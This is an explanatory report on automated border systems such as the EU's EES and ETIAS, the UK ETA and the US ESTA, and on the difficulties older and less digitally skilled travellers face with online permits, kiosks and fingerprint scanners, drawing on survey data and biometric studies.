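# Automated border checks, older and less digitally skilled travellers, and the right to a human decision

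## What an automated border does and who has trouble with it

In an automated border check, a machine does all or part of the work of checking a traveller's identity, documents or right to enter. Previously, an officer in a booth looked at the passport and the traveller's face, sometimes asked a question, and stamped a page. States have since moved parts of this work to websites, self-service terminals, fingerprint scanners, cameras and automatic gates. There are still officers, but a traveller may now deal with several machines before meeting an officer.

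The newest large system of this kind is the Entry/Exit System (EES), an EU database that has replaced passport stamps. It covers short-stay visitors (up to 90 days in any 180) who are not nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, whether or not they need a visa. According to the Council of the EU's *How the entry/exit system works*, the database holds each visitor's passport details, facial image and fingerprints, the date and place of every entry and exit, and any refusal of entry. Only visa-free visitors give fingerprints for the EES, and children under 12 and people who physically cannot give prints are exempt. Twenty-nine countries use the system, according to eu-LISA (2026), the EU agency that runs it. They are all the EU members except Cyprus and Ireland, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The EES started on 12 October 2025 and has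 operated in full since 10 April 2026.

### One journey, in order

A British woman of 78 is flying to Spain for a fortnight. For many other destinations, she would first need an online travel permit, which travellers apply for on a website or app before departure. She would enter her passport details, personal details and information about the trip, pay, and receive an approval or refusal tied to her passport. The United States (with its ESTA) and the United Kingdom (with its ETA) already require such a permit from many visitors who need no visa. The EU's version, ETIAS, will cost €20 and last three years or until the passport expires, according to Travel Tomorrow, but nobody can apply for it yet. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August, and by October Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a launch this year unlikely. For now, she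 can go to Spain without filling in a form beforehand, while a Spanish friend who visits her needs a UK ETA.

The carrier check is next. The airline's staff or check-in software take her passport details and, if the destination requires a permit, look for a valid one. The airline then either issues a boarding pass or refuses to carry her. A traveller whose permit is missing or mistyped can lose the trip at this stage without meeting a border officer.

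On arrival she may find a kiosk, a self-service terminal where travellers scan a passport, give biometrics and answer questions. According to EuroAirport's *How does automation ease border crossings for non EU nationals*, by the time the traveller reaches the desk, the officer has received the information from the kiosk, including the results of checks against other databases, a confirmation of identity, and the number of days she may still stay. Kiosks are common at big airports (Brussels has 61) but far from universal. At small French airports, travellers do everything at the guard's booth, according to The Connexion's *Process at ports, airports and railway stations*. Ryanair's *How does the EES registration process work at the airport?* directs anyone without a biometric passport, the kind with a chip, straight to a border control desk. If she had gone by Eurostar, she might have used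 a kiosk in London, since travellers from St Pancras go through the EES before they leave the UK.

Travellers have their faces photographed at a kiosk or booth, and visa-free visitors also have their fingerprints scanned. If the scanner cannot obtain a usable image, this is called a failure to capture. On a first visit, the system stores the images in a new file. On later visits, software compares the traveller with the stored file and either matches or rejects them. A false rejection occurs when the software fails to match a person to their own record. The file is valid for three years, according to the UK government's *European Entry/Exit System*, so someone who goes to Spain every spring should seldom have to register from scratch, though she will have to give a fingerprint or photo again when she leaves.

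Some airports also have e-gates. The traveller lays her passport on a reader and looks into a camera, and the gate opens if the machine accepts the passport and the face. In *Ask the Expert* (May 2026), the British travel trade association ABTA described EES countries' use of e-gates for British passengers as helpful but inconsistent.

If the gate stays shut, the scanner cannot read a traveller's fingerprints, or a database check turns something up, the system usually refers the traveller to a border guard, who can look at them and ask questions. The referral takes time, but it does not mean the traveller has been refused entry.

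The European Union's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Automated Self-Service System* (2025) sets out the last step, in which a guard verifies what the kiosk collected, asks questions if needed, then authorises or refuses entry. The EES recorded 19,985 refusals in the first three months of 2026. The most common ground was failure to justify the purpose and conditions of the stay (7,202 cases). Another 4,353 people had already used up their 90 days. Only 17 refusals were for declining to provide biometric data. The count leaves out crossing points that had not yet switched the system on, and refusing to give a fingerprint is different from being unable to give one. Still, the figures make it unlikely that many people are being turned back simply for refusing to use the scanner.

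### Help from a person, and a decision by a person

Travellers who say they want "a human" at the border may mean human assistance or a human decision. Human assistance means that a person helps the traveller use the system, without necessarily deciding anything. An attendant who turns the passport the right way round, reads the screen aloud and shows the traveller where to put her fingers is giving assistance, but has no say in whether she enters Spain.

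A human decision means that a person with authority to change the outcome decides the case or reviews it. Suppose the EES shows an entry in January and no exit, so by May the traveller appears to have overstayed. She actually flew home in January from an airport that had not yet started using the system. A guard who looks at her boarding pass, accepts her explanation and admits her has made a human decision. This example is invented, but eu-LISA did warn that the automatic calculation of days was unreliable during the roll-out because the system was missing many entries and exits, and that the results were to be disregarded.

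Help with using the machines and a right to human review cannot replace each other. More attendants in the arrivals hall would not help the woman with the missing exit, who may have no trouble using kiosks. Nor would a right to have an officer review a refusal help a man who gave up halfway through a permit form, because nobody has refused him anything. One guard can do both jobs, and under the EU's procedure the guards who help at the kiosks belong to the same service as the guards who decide. A section below covers the legal question of how much a guard must consider before the decision counts as human.

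### Age, skills and devices

Under the EU's standard measure, a person has "basic digital skills" if they can do at least one activity in each of five areas: information, communication, content creation, safety and problem solving. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 40% of people in the EU lacked these skills in 2025, even though 93% used the internet every week. In the 2023 round of the same survey, 28% of people aged 65 to 74 had at least basic skills, compared with 70% of people aged 16 to 24, according to Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024).

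The 28% figure probably makes the problem at a border look worse than it is, because someone who emails, shops and banks online every day can still fail the test on a single area. *One in three people lack digital skills* (Guilloton, 2026) found that almost all internet users in France communicated well online, but many struggled with word processing, spreadsheets and privacy settings, none of which a permit form or kiosk needs. Older internet users' habits also suggest a milder problem. In the EU, 61% of internet users aged 65 to 74 bank online, compared with 78% of those aged 25 to 64.

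However, the EU survey stops at age 74, and digital skills fall most steeply after that. Guilloton reports that 82% of French people aged 75 and over lacked digital skills in 2025, and that 49% did not use the internet at all. EU citizens do not register in the EES, so figures about them bear mainly on trips to places such as Britain and the United States. For the EES, the relevant figures are those from visitors' own countries, and the best evidence here is British.

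Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026) uses data from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a long-running survey of older people, collected in 2023–24. The charity sorts people aged 65 and over in England into four groups. It counts 15% as digitally included, 47% as partially included, 25% as partially excluded and 13% as excluded, which means that they never go online. Two-thirds of the partially excluded have help with going online some or all of the time. The averages hide a steep slope by age:

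| Share of older people in England, 2023–24 (Age UK) | 65–74 | 75–84 | 85+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go online | 5% | 19% | 29% |
| Bank online | 72% | 51% | 31% |
| Look up government services online | 53% | 34% | 22% |
| Buy public transport tickets online | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| Use government services online, such as claiming benefits | 18% | 9% | 6% |

The bottom row is the closest everyday equivalent to applying for a travel permit. It may understate people's ability, since someone who claims no benefits may be able to do this task but has little reason to.

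Phones matter because some permits and border tools come as apps. Age UK reports that 33% of older people in the UK, or 4.3 million, do not use a smartphone, and 12% have no mobile phone of any kind. The page is undated, but its figures are consistent with newer data for England, where the average across Age UK's four groups, weighted by group size, is about 70% who go online with a smartphone.

People with no internet connection at home are a smaller and older group. They make up 6% of UK adults, according to *Adults' media use and attitudes* (2026), an annual study by the communications regulator Ofcom. Its key findings, reported in ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026), show that 66% of them are 75 or older and another 17% are between 65 and 74. Some 42% had asked somebody else to do something online for them, and many would presumably get a travel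 permit the same way.

The gap in internet use between the generations is closing, at least below 75. In *The digital divide in later life*, Vevera, Iftimoaei and Baciu (2026) found that the difference between people aged 25–64 and 65–74 across the EU fell from 42.1 percentage points in 2013 to 17.1 in 2025. In Denmark it has disappeared, while in Greece it is still 43.7 points. I don't expect the problem to go away as today's fifty-year-olds age, though, because people who have digital skills at 65 can lose them by 85. According to Age UK, 920,000 older people cut down their internet use in a single year.

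### What "older" lumps together

Older travellers are stopped at a border by several separate problems, which arise at different steps, and not by age itself. When Age UK surveyed people who never go online about their reasons, 49% said that their IT skills were not good enough, 12% that they lacked good equipment, 8% that their vision was too poor and 5% that they had health problems.

Not having a device causes trouble almost only at the permit stage, because the EES requires nothing before travel and the airport supplies the hardware at a kiosk. Lack of digital practice causes trouble with both the permit form and the kiosk, where travellers have to work out an unfamiliar screen with a queue behind them. It does not affect whether a camera recognises their faces.

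Poor sight makes it harder to read screens and small print and to find the passport slot or the camera. Poor hearing matters more when instructions come over a loudspeaker or a guard asks questions through a glass partition. Stiff or shaking hands make it harder to type, lay a passport flat and hold fingers still on a scanner. Cognitive decline can affect every step, including the conversation with the guard, because the traveller has to remember passwords, follow a sequence and give a consistent account of her plans. Age UK discusses passwords and dexterity as barriers to going online, but it did not study people at borders, so the links to particular steps here are inferences.

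Worn fingerprints are a separate problem from poor digital skills. A retired programmer whose fingertips have lost their ridges may complete the permit form easily and then fail at the scanner. Official figures do not yet show how common this is. eu-LISA counted 978,940 exemptions from fingerprinting in the first quarter of 2026, but that total combines children under 12 with people who physically cannot give prints.

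Many older people have none of these difficulties. Age UK interviewed Trevor, an 85-year-old engineer who used to run a regional airline and tracks his household spending in Excel. In Ofcom's tests, people aged 55 to 74 were the best at telling paid search results from ordinary ones. How widely people used the internet and how confident they were with the task predicted their performance better than age alone.

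Many younger people struggle too. About a quarter of EU residents aged 16 to 24 lacked basic digital skills in 2025, and nearly half did in Bulgaria and Romania, according to the Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026). In the UK, Good Things Foundation's *Digital Nation 2026* (2026) counts 8 million adults without basic digital skills, and Age UK's *Offline overlooked* counts 4.9 million people aged 65 and over without them. The two charities may measure skills differently, but if their figures are roughly comparable, about three million of those adults are under 65. Restricting a manual route, where travellers complete the same step with a person or on paper, to pensioners would therefore exclude many people who need it.

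### Three kinds of harm

The most serious practical harm is being unable to travel. This can happen when a traveller cannot complete a permit application, when an airline will not let her board, or when she decides the process is too difficult for her and stays at home. Border statistics miss people in the last group because they never reach a border.

Delay and indignity are probably much more common. ABTA reported that most British passengers got through the EES with little delay but some waited a long time, which is harder on people who cannot stand for an hour. Indignity is difficult to count. Elizabeth, a 64-year-old with a clinical sciences degree, told Age UK how people responded when she could not manage digital services: "Oh, don't you know that by now?" She was talking about daily life rather than airports, but travellers who struggle with the machines in an arrivals hall can have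 the same experience in front of strangers.

The third harm is a wrong decision, such as a permit refused because of a mistaken database match, a false rejection that a guard takes as evidence of fraud, or a recorded overstay that never happened. Digital skill gives little protection against these errors, and a helper at the kiosk cannot correct them. It is also hard to establish how often they happen, because eu-LISA's refusal figures give the grounds on which guards turned people away but not how many refusals were mistaken.

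## Applying online before travel

The British woman on her way to Spain needs no permit, but her Spanish friend needs one to visit her in return. Suppose the friend is Carmen, who is 79. Before flying to London, she has to get an electronic travel authorisation (ETA) from home, on her own devices, with no attendant or border guard nearby. The UK issued 24.8 million ETAs between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to the Home Office's *Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) factsheet* (2026). The ministry calls applying "quick and simple", and for most people it probably is, since most app users get an automatic decision within minutes. Someone who gets stuck is much worse off, because nearly all of the official help is online too.

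### Carmen's application

Carmen can apply on GOV.UK, the British government's website, or through the government's "UK ETA" app. The official guide, *Using the 'UK ETA' app*, specifies Android 12 or later, or an iPhone 7 or newer with iOS 16. Apple never released iOS 16 for the iPhone 7, so the oldest iPhone that works is the iPhone 8. An Android phone must also have near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. An older person with a grandchild's old smartphone may therefore be unable to use the app. The app is also available only in English, which could stop Carmen from using it even if she has good digital skills.

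The website works without a recent phone, but Carmen has to upload a photo of her passport and another of her face. Most people would take both with a phone. Someone who has only a desktop computer needs a digital camera, a scanner or help from another person.

Applicants need an email address because the decision comes by email. According to *Get an electronic travel authorisation (ETA) to visit the UK*, the main GOV.UK page on the scheme, travellers must wait for that email before they set off. A woman whose son set up her email account years ago, and who no longer knows the password, could complete the form and never see the decision. She could still check her status online if she knew that the service existed.

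On the app, Carmen photographs the photo page of her passport, then lays the phone on the closed passport to read the chip. She may have to take the cases off both and move the phone around until it beeps. She then holds the phone in front of her face for a scan, which confirms that she is a real person, and takes a separate photo. Unsteady hands make all of this harder. Travellers who cannot complete the passport or face scan can skip it without affecting the outcome, according to *Contact UK Visas and Immigration for help*. This is a sensible concession, but it helps only travellers who know about it. Without the chip scan, the app takes the passport details from the photograph, and Carmen has to check them herself. If she misses a wrong digit, her application will be delayed or rejected.

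The questions on the ETA application cover the applicant's address, job, other nationalities and criminal convictions, and any involvement in war crimes, terrorism or extremism. Most visitors can answer easily, but the question about nationality causes problems for some older emigrants. A woman who was born in Leeds and moved to Toronto in 1970 is probably still a British citizen, even if she has travelled on a Canadian passport ever since, and British citizens cannot get an ETA. She needs a British passport or a certificate that proves her right to live in the UK. Temporary Home Office guidance allows airlines to accept an expired British passport alongside a valid foreign one if the personal details match and the British passport was issued in 1989 or later. This does not help someone who last held a British passport in the 1970s, and may not help someone whose old passport is in her maiden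 name.

Applicants pay by card, Apple Pay or Google Pay. The bank may then require a security code or a confirmation in its own app, so a person who has completed the permit form can still fail the bank's check. According to Age UK, only about half of people aged 75 to 84 in England bank online, and the others presumably have no banking app.

The decision usually arrives within a day but can take three working days. Carmen cannot correct a submitted form. If she has made a mistake or her photo fails, she has to apply again and pay another £20.

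Practised users can also get stuck. In *UK ETA app not working, anyone else?*, a thread on the travel writer Rick Steves's forum, an Android user reported that the app read their passport chip but failed at the photo and directed them to apply online. The website then directed them back to the app. One post doesn't show how often this happens, but this user knew to look for help on a forum. Someone who didn't would probably have abandoned the application.

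### Sites that imitate the official one

Before any of this, Carmen has to find the right website among commercial ones. The problem is clearest with ETIAS, the EU's future permit, which companies are already selling although nobody can yet apply for it. *The rules for travelling to 30 European countries* (2024), a leaflet from Frontex, the EU's border agency, warned of dozens of sites that claimed to be official. They used the EU's logo, and some collected travellers' personal data. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) reported that Frontex and ECTAA, a European travel agents' association, had detected more than 150 fraudulent sites by October 2026. Some of the increase may come from more thorough searching.

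Travel agencies and other intermediaries may lawfully apply for a client and charge for the work. The usual advice to avoid any site that charges more than the official fee is safe, but it does not separate fraud from legitimate business. For ETIAS, intermediaries will have to submit the application through the official website, according to *7 myths and facts about ETIAS*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A traveller therefore has to judge whether a company will submit the form and whether it can be trusted with her passport number and card details, and she can learn little about either from the design of its website.

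According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Revision; Arrival and Departure Record (Form I-94)* (2025), an official notice that also covers the ESTA, fraudulent sites take "exorbitant fees" for applications that may never reach the agency, in which case the traveller cannot board. Getting help afterwards is difficult. The British authorities, for example, refer people who applied through another website and received no confirmation back to that website.

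Older people may not be especially easy to fool here, since avoiding the trap depends largely on spotting paid search results, which people aged 55 to 74 did well in Ofcom's tests. People over 75 may do worse, and there seems to be no public count of victims by age for any of these permits. Visitors over 70 do stand to lose more in one respect, because ETIAS will be free for them and any fee they pay will be entirely for filling in a free form.

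### Turned away at check-in

Suppose Carmen's application never went through, and she goes to the airport in Madrid without knowing it. An ETA has no paper document, so she can't notice that one is missing. At check-in, the airline runs an automated check against Home Office records and finds no permission. According to the Home Office, visitors without an ETA cannot board unless they are exempt.

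Failure at this point is worse than failure at the border. If a scanner at Málaga cannot read a British visitor's fingerprints, a guard nearby can still let her in. In Madrid, Carmen is dealing with an airline employee who cannot issue an ETA. The employee may believe her, but airlines face penalties for carrying passengers without permission, so they have little reason to take the risk. She misses her flight because a record is missing, and there is no refusal for a British officer to review.

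A passenger with a suitable phone may still be able to apply at the airport and make the trip. The airline FLYONE has a leaflet, *How to apply for an ETA at the airport*, which explains how to use the app and recommends a well-lit place with a good internet connection. This will often work, since most decisions on the app take minutes. For passengers without a compatible phone, the leaflet gives a web address, which is of little use to someone in a terminal without a device.

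The system itself can also fail. *Heading to the UK?* (Stevens, 2026) reported that technical problems in June 2026 kept some travellers from getting the ETA they needed for flights, trains and ferries. The fault was over by 5 June, according to *Flying to the U.K.?* (Morrison, 2026). People who had applied weeks earlier would have had no reason to notice, but the fault put late applicants at risk, including anyone who had spent the previous days trying to get the form to work.

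A permit can also lapse without any visible sign. An ETA lasts two years or until the passport expires, whichever comes first, and it works only with the passport used in the application. An ESTA is also generally valid for two years, according to the US government's *Visa Waiver Program and ESTA application*. A traveller who needed help with the form has to apply again, and arrange help again, when she renews her passport.

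### What each country offers instead

The alternatives to applying online without help differ considerably between schemes. The table gives the rules for three permits and for the New Zealand Traveller Declaration, which everyone entering New Zealand must complete.

| | UK ETA | US ESTA | EU ETIAS (not yet open) | New Zealand declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone else apply? | Yes; on the app only if the traveller is with them, otherwise on the website | Yes | Yes, with a declaration of representation | Yes |
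| Paper form | No | No | No | Yes, on arrival |
| Telephone help | No, webchat only | General information line | Hard to assess before launch | Yes, but staff cannot fill in the form |
| Fee | £20 | $40.62 | €20 | Free |
| Age exemption from the fee | None | None | Under 18 and over 70 | Not applicable |

The UK gives the least help to someone who is offline. Its immigration service does not take ETA questions by telephone, so people who cannot use a website still have to use one to ask for help. Carmen's best alternative to applying online herself is to have someone else apply for her. A neighbour can use the app if Carmen is in the room for the face scan, but a daughter in another city has to use the website and needs photos of Carmen's passport and face.

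**The United States** has a telephone line for questions about its border programmes, and a separate number for text telephone users. Applications go through the ESTA website or app. A relative or travel agent may apply for the traveller, but must supply the traveller's photograph under a change that the White House budget office has cleared on an emergency basis.

In the December 2025 notice, U.S. Customs and Border Protection proposed to end website applications for new ESTAs and accept them only through its mobile app. Its main reason is fraud. The app can read the passport's chip and compare the portrait stored there with a live photo, while the website relies on uploaded images. The agency counted more than 8,000 invalid passport photos that led to negative or failed face comparisons, and it believes some applicants upload poor images on purpose. It also found hundreds of fraudulent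 ESTAs. These are real weaknesses, but the agency did not say how many of the invalid photos were poor by accident. It concedes that the change "may present some initial challenges" but offers no alternative for travellers without a smartphone. According to Age UK's figures, about a third of older people in the UK do not have one.

Relatives could still apply for a traveller under the proposal, but possibly not from a distance. If the app compares a live photo with the passport chip, the traveller and her passport presumably have to be next to the helper's phone. The form would also become longer. The agency wants to require five years of social media and, where feasible, to add phone numbers from the last five years, email addresses from the last ten, and the birth dates and birthplaces of parents, siblings, spouse and children. It estimates that an application on the app would take 22 minutes,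 which looks low for an 80-year-old who has to find out where a parent was born.

None of this had taken effect by 3 December 2026. US procedure normally requires two notices before the budget office rules on a changed form. This notice was the first, and *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (van der Velde, 2026) found no sign of the second. The agency tried to make the social media question compulsory in 2021 and 2022, but the question was optional after the budget office's review, which suggests that the outcome is open this time too. But that review concerned social media, so it is weak evidence of how the office will regard an app-only form.

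The EU has not yet opened ETIAS or set a new launch date. In December 2025 the system's developers still planned to launch it by the end of 2026, according to eu-LISA's *EES-ETIAS Advisory Group reviews progress*. The official website now says the EU will announce the date several months ahead, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. Because no date had been announced by mid-October, a start in 2026 is very unlikely.

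When ETIAS opens, travellers will apply on one official website or an official app. The app was still in development when AARP, an American organisation for older people, published *5 Things to Know About ETIAS, Likely Delayed to 2027*. A friend, relative or travel agency may apply on the traveller's behalf, according to the *ETIAS info pack* (2024). The *ETIAS ETA summary table* (2025) from ETOA, a European tourism trade body, adds that this requires a declaration of representation. The declaration is an extra form, but it creates a record of who filled in the application and with whose consent.

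Everyone who travels without a visa must apply, whatever their age, but because the permit is free for people over 70, some may assume they don't need one and discover their mistake at the check-in desk. The EU's ETIAS *Info Pack* (2026) corrects a similar false belief, that only people aged 18 to 70 need to apply. The cut-off also causes confusion. The Connexion's *Is there an exemption for over-70s?* gives it as 70 and over, while the EU regulation waives the fee for people above 70, so a traveller who is exactly 70 should expect to pay.

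**New Zealand** is the only one of the four with a paper form. Travellers may use the website, the app or the form, or have someone they trust complete the declaration for them, according to New Zealand Traveller Declaration's *Support and resources*. The service also has an Easy Read guide, written in short sentences for people who find ordinary text difficult. According to the guide, the declaration takes about ten minutes.

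The paper form is far better than a missed flight, but it also has limits. Travellers have to answer in English and in capital letters, and New Zealand Customs' *Translated NZTD paper declaration forms* provides translations only for reference. Travellers cannot print the form at home and fill it in at their own pace, because the online copy, New Zealand Customs' *New Zealand Traveller Declaration (NZTD) paper declaration (Air)* (2023), is a sample that officers will not accept. They have to complete the real form after a long flight.

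The other three could not simply copy New Zealand's paper form. The declaration is mostly about what travellers are carrying and where they have been, so officials can deal with it on arrival, whereas a permit lets a government check people before they board. New Zealand itself requires a separate online permit, the NZeTA, from most visitors who need no visa, and the paper declaration does not replace it. A paper application for a permit would have to arrive by post weeks ahead and somebody would have to type it in, which is slow and costs money but is possible. Canada's immigration regulations let people apply for its equivalent permit on paper or by other means if a physical or mental disability prevents them from applying electronically, but being unused to computers does not qualify.

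### Lessons from the pandemic

During the pandemic, several governments made online declarations compulsory at short notice, and even some capable travellers struggled to complete them. Jim Brand, a recently retired consultant from New Zealand, booked a week in Queensland in 2022. He was comfortable with computers and had completed the paperwork to leave New Zealand, but he owned no smartphone and did not travel with a laptop. To fly home, he had to file the declaration and upload a Covid test result while abroad. His travel agent could not find an alternative. He eventually used a computer at his holiday apartments, met a system error, spent two hours on the form and then telephoned the customs service, whose staff helped him. Consumer NZ's *NZ Traveller Declaration*, which reports his case, cites Customs as saying that travellers could ask for a paper form at check-in, but neither Brand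 nor his travel agent knew about this option.

The case also shows that access to a device depends on where someone is. A person who goes online only on a desktop computer counts as an internet user in most surveys, but has no device to use in a hotel room or a departure lounge. Forms due shortly before a return flight are particularly hard for this group to complete.

Canada's ArriveCAN was a larger example. Nearly everyone entering the country had to submit their travel and vaccination details through it until the end of September 2022. The name suggests a phone app, but travellers could also use a website, and another person could submit the details for them. Even so, Canadian news reports described older people who arrived without having completed it, and the border officers' union complained that its members were spending their time on technical support. These accounts are believable,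 and they come from people who saw the problem, but they do not give a failure rate for any age group. ArriveCAN has been voluntary since October 2022. Travellers can use it to send a customs declaration ahead, and those who do not can make the declaration at the airport. (A later section covers the quarantine orders that ArriveCAN sent to people by mistake.)

Australia introduced its Digital Passenger Declaration in February 2022 and withdrew it five months later, when the responsible minister acknowledged that it needed much more work to be easy to use. Travellers continued to fill in the paper Incoming Passenger Card, which the digital form was eventually meant to replace. In late 2024 Australia began testing a new digital version on a small number of flights. Older people were clearly not the only ones who had difficulty with the 2022 form, and there is no good evidence of how much more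 difficulty they had than other travellers.

### The missing figures

No government appears to have published how applicants of different ages get on with the ETA, the ESTA, the New Zealand declaration, ArriveCAN or the Australian form. The Home Office publishes the number of ETA applications, grants and rejections, but even an age breakdown of those figures would leave out the people who matter most here, because someone who gives up at the passport scan never submits an application. The American count of failed photos leaves these people out too.

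Two other figures would be more useful: the share of people, by age, who start an application but do not finish it, and the number of passengers whom airlines turn away for lack of a permit. Governments could probably produce the first without collecting anything new, because age is easy to establish for anyone who gets as far as entering passport details. Airlines are best placed to count the second. Until somebody publishes figures like these, the case that online permits keep older people at home rests on surveys of general digital skills, a few individual stories and the design of the forms. That evidence is enough to show that some people must be failing, but not whether they number one in a hundred older travellers or one in ten.

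### Leaving it to the family

All four systems rely heavily on relatives and friends to help people apply. This works well for many people. An application is needed every two or three years and takes a practised person perhaps twenty minutes, so it adds little work for a son or niece who already helps with online banking.

It does not help people who have nobody to ask. Age UK's figures imply that roughly 8% of people aged 65 and over in England are partially excluded online and get no help with it, not counting those who never go online. Some of them do not travel, and some could manage the form alone. The rest can pay a travel agent, provided they can tell a genuine agent from a lookalike site.

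Getting help with an application can compromise a traveller's privacy. The helper sees the traveller's passport, address and often her bank card. For a UK ETA, the helper also has to enter details of any criminal convictions, including the offence and the sentence. A grandmother who has hidden a conviction from her family for decades would have to tell the grandson filling in her form, lie to the British government or give up the trip. Under the American proposal, helpers would also learn about a traveller's social media accounts and old email addresses.

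A traveller who needs help with the form still depends on the helper after it is submitted. If the helper enters his own email address, the decision and reference number go to him, and the traveller has to get that number from him before UK immigration staff can help her. An early *Traveller fact sheet* for the New Zealand declaration advised helpers to enter the traveller's own email address instead. This works only if she has an email account and can open it.

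Travellers may be held responsible for mistakes that a helper makes on their application. The Home Office's *Electronic Travel Authorisation* (2026), its guidance for staff who decide ETA cases, requires them to refuse an application that contains false information, whether or not the applicant knew about it. The rule also covers false information in an earlier ETA application. If a nephew hurries through his aunt's form and leaves out her recent conviction, she could therefore be refused an ETA for this trip and a later one. She cannot amend the form once he has submitted it, and she has no right of appeal. However, the guidance refers staff to separate instructions on mistakes, so they may treat an innocent mistake more leniently than the rule suggests. In New Zealand, a false declaration can lead to an instant fine of at least NZ$400 and, in serious cases, prosecution.

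A government could reduce most of these problems at modest cost by letting trained staff complete the form over the telephone and read the answers back before submitting it. The traveller would not need a computer or smartphone, or have to share her answers with her family, and a recording would show who had made any error. She would still need a photograph, which a post office, library or consulate could take, but some travellers would have a long journey to reach one.

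## Fingerprint scanners and ageing skin

The British woman of 78 needs no permit for Spain, so the fingerprint scanner is probably the first machine that could give her serious trouble. It has to capture clear images of the ridges on four of her fingertips. There is strong evidence that such images get worse from middle age onwards, but much less on how often older travellers fail fingerprint checks at a border as a result.

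### How a scanner reads a finger

The most common scanners are optical and work by touch. The traveller presses her fingers on a glass plate while a lamp shines on its underside at an angle. Where the valleys of the fingerprint leave a thin layer of air above the glass, the glass reflects the light into a camera. Where a ridge touches the glass, much of the light passes into the skin and never reaches the camera. The resulting picture shows dark ridges on a pale background.

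Poor contact between the skin and the glass produces a poor image. Dry skin touches the glass only in places, so a continuous ridge can appear as a row of dots. Pressing too lightly produces shallow ridges and too small a print, according to *Cross-Modal Registration Between 3D and 2D Fingerprints* (2026), a laboratory study that used several kinds of scanner. A finger bent by arthritis may not lie flat enough to leave a complete print.

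Software then records the positions of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. When the traveller returns, it compares her new minutiae with the stored ones, calculates a similarity score, and accepts her if the score is above a threshold. A poor image hides some real minutiae, and gaps in the ridges look like extra minutiae. This lowers the score and may cause a false rejection.

To catch bad images early, the EES checks new fingerprints with NFIQ-2, a free program that predicts how well matching software will be able to use an image. Scores range from 0 (very poor) to 100 (excellent). According to secunet's *EU publishes biometric quality requirements for the Entry/Exit System*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the program with German government agencies and other partners, using machine learning to train it.

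Low-quality fingerprint images can therefore cause problems on both first and later visits. On a first visit, the kiosk may reject repeated scans and then end the attempt, which is called a failure to capture. If the system stores a poor image instead, the traveller may be falsely rejected months later, even if her new print is better.

### Portuguese passports

The larger of the two main studies on age is Beslay, Galbally and Haraksim's *Automatic fingerprint recognition* (2018), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Portuguese government supplied prints it had collected for passports, mostly of index fingers. After removing duplicates and other errors, the researchers had 426,336 prints. Of these, 56,291 came from people aged 65 to 98 and the rest from people aged 25 or under, with none from people aged 26 to 64.

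People over 65 had the lowest fingerprint quality of any group, including children. Average quality fell in a straight line between 65 and 90, and at 65 it was similar to that of 4-year-olds. By extending the line backwards, the researchers estimated that the decline begins at 40 to 45, but they had no data from those ages to check this.

Older people's prints are more usable than the comparison with 4-year-olds suggests. The researchers also ran two matching programs on 87,011 pairs of prints, each pair from the same finger on two occasions. With one program, older people's prints matched about as well as children's, and with the other they matched better. The average similarity score at age 65 equalled that of children aged 8 to 11. One explanation is that developers train quality programs on adults' prints, so the programs may misjudge children's. The researchers thought this could affect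 older people's scores as well.

Similarity scores still fell steadily with age after 65, and young adults did clearly better than any older group. The evidence for the oldest people is limited, with only 30 pairs from 84-year-olds compared with 908 from 65-year-olds.

Beslay and colleagues also found that, among people over 65, the average similarity score fell by 10–20% when the two prints were taken about six years apart, or about 1.5–3% a year. The EES keeps a file for three years after the traveller's last exit, so every trip extends it. If a woman registers at 74 and goes to Spain every spring, the system may still be comparing her with the same prints when she is 84, unless a guard has replaced them. Many of the lower scores may still be well above the threshold, however, so a 20% drop in the average score does not mean that the software rejects 20% of people.

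Labelling errors, rather than skin, caused some failed matches. In about 4.8% of the pairs with good images, the two prints hardly matched at all. The researchers inspected 100 of these pairs and found mislabelled fingers in every one, such as a left index finger filed as a right one. A traveller's prints may therefore fail to match because somebody mislabelled them years earlier.

The 2019 journal version, *A Study of Age and Ageing in Fingerprint Biometrics*, describes the data as coming from "real operational conditions", which is a strength compared with laboratory work. But the data came from passport applications, where staff have more time than in an arrivals hall.

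### Visa applicants

*A large-scale operational study of fingerprint quality and demographics* (Galbally, Cepilovs and colleagues, 2024) filled the gap between ages 26 and 64. The researchers, who work at eu-LISA, analysed ten-finger records from 15,942 people who applied for visas between March and May 2022. Staff had taken the prints at 115 locations, typically consulates, using the same model of optical scanner. The researchers received the NFIQ-2 scores and basic details about each applicant, but not the images, and did not test matching.

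Print quality stayed stable from age 12 until about 45 to 50 and then declined in a straight line, much as the earlier team had guessed. Women's prints averaged 49 and men's 59, a gap that was fairly constant from the mid-teens onwards. Older women such as our traveller are therefore at a disadvantage because of both their age and their sex.

The researchers explain each of these patterns differently. Women's ridges are on average thinner and closer together, and the researchers suspect that manufacturers have designed scanners and software around men's fingers. They attribute the decline with age to drier, less elastic skin and to conditions such as arthritis. The study did not test either explanation directly. Under both explanations, the finger still carries enough information to identify its owner but the scanner fails to capture it, so engineers could try to improve the scanner.

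Galbally and colleagues warn of "a potential risk of age-based discrimination against elders" if more older people fail to give usable prints. This is a reasonable inference from the scores, but the researchers did not count failures at a border.

They also found that thumbs gave the best prints, followed by index, middle and ring fingers, with little fingers well behind. The EES scans the four fingers of the right hand, including the two that give the worst prints, but not the thumb. It also scans all four at once, which makes it harder to control the pressure of each finger.

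The study compares people of different ages at a single time, so if the older applicants had done more manual work, some of the difference would come from their jobs. The Portuguese study partly deals with this problem because it compared prints from the same fingers several years apart, and the scores fell there too.

### Why the studies cannot give a failure rate

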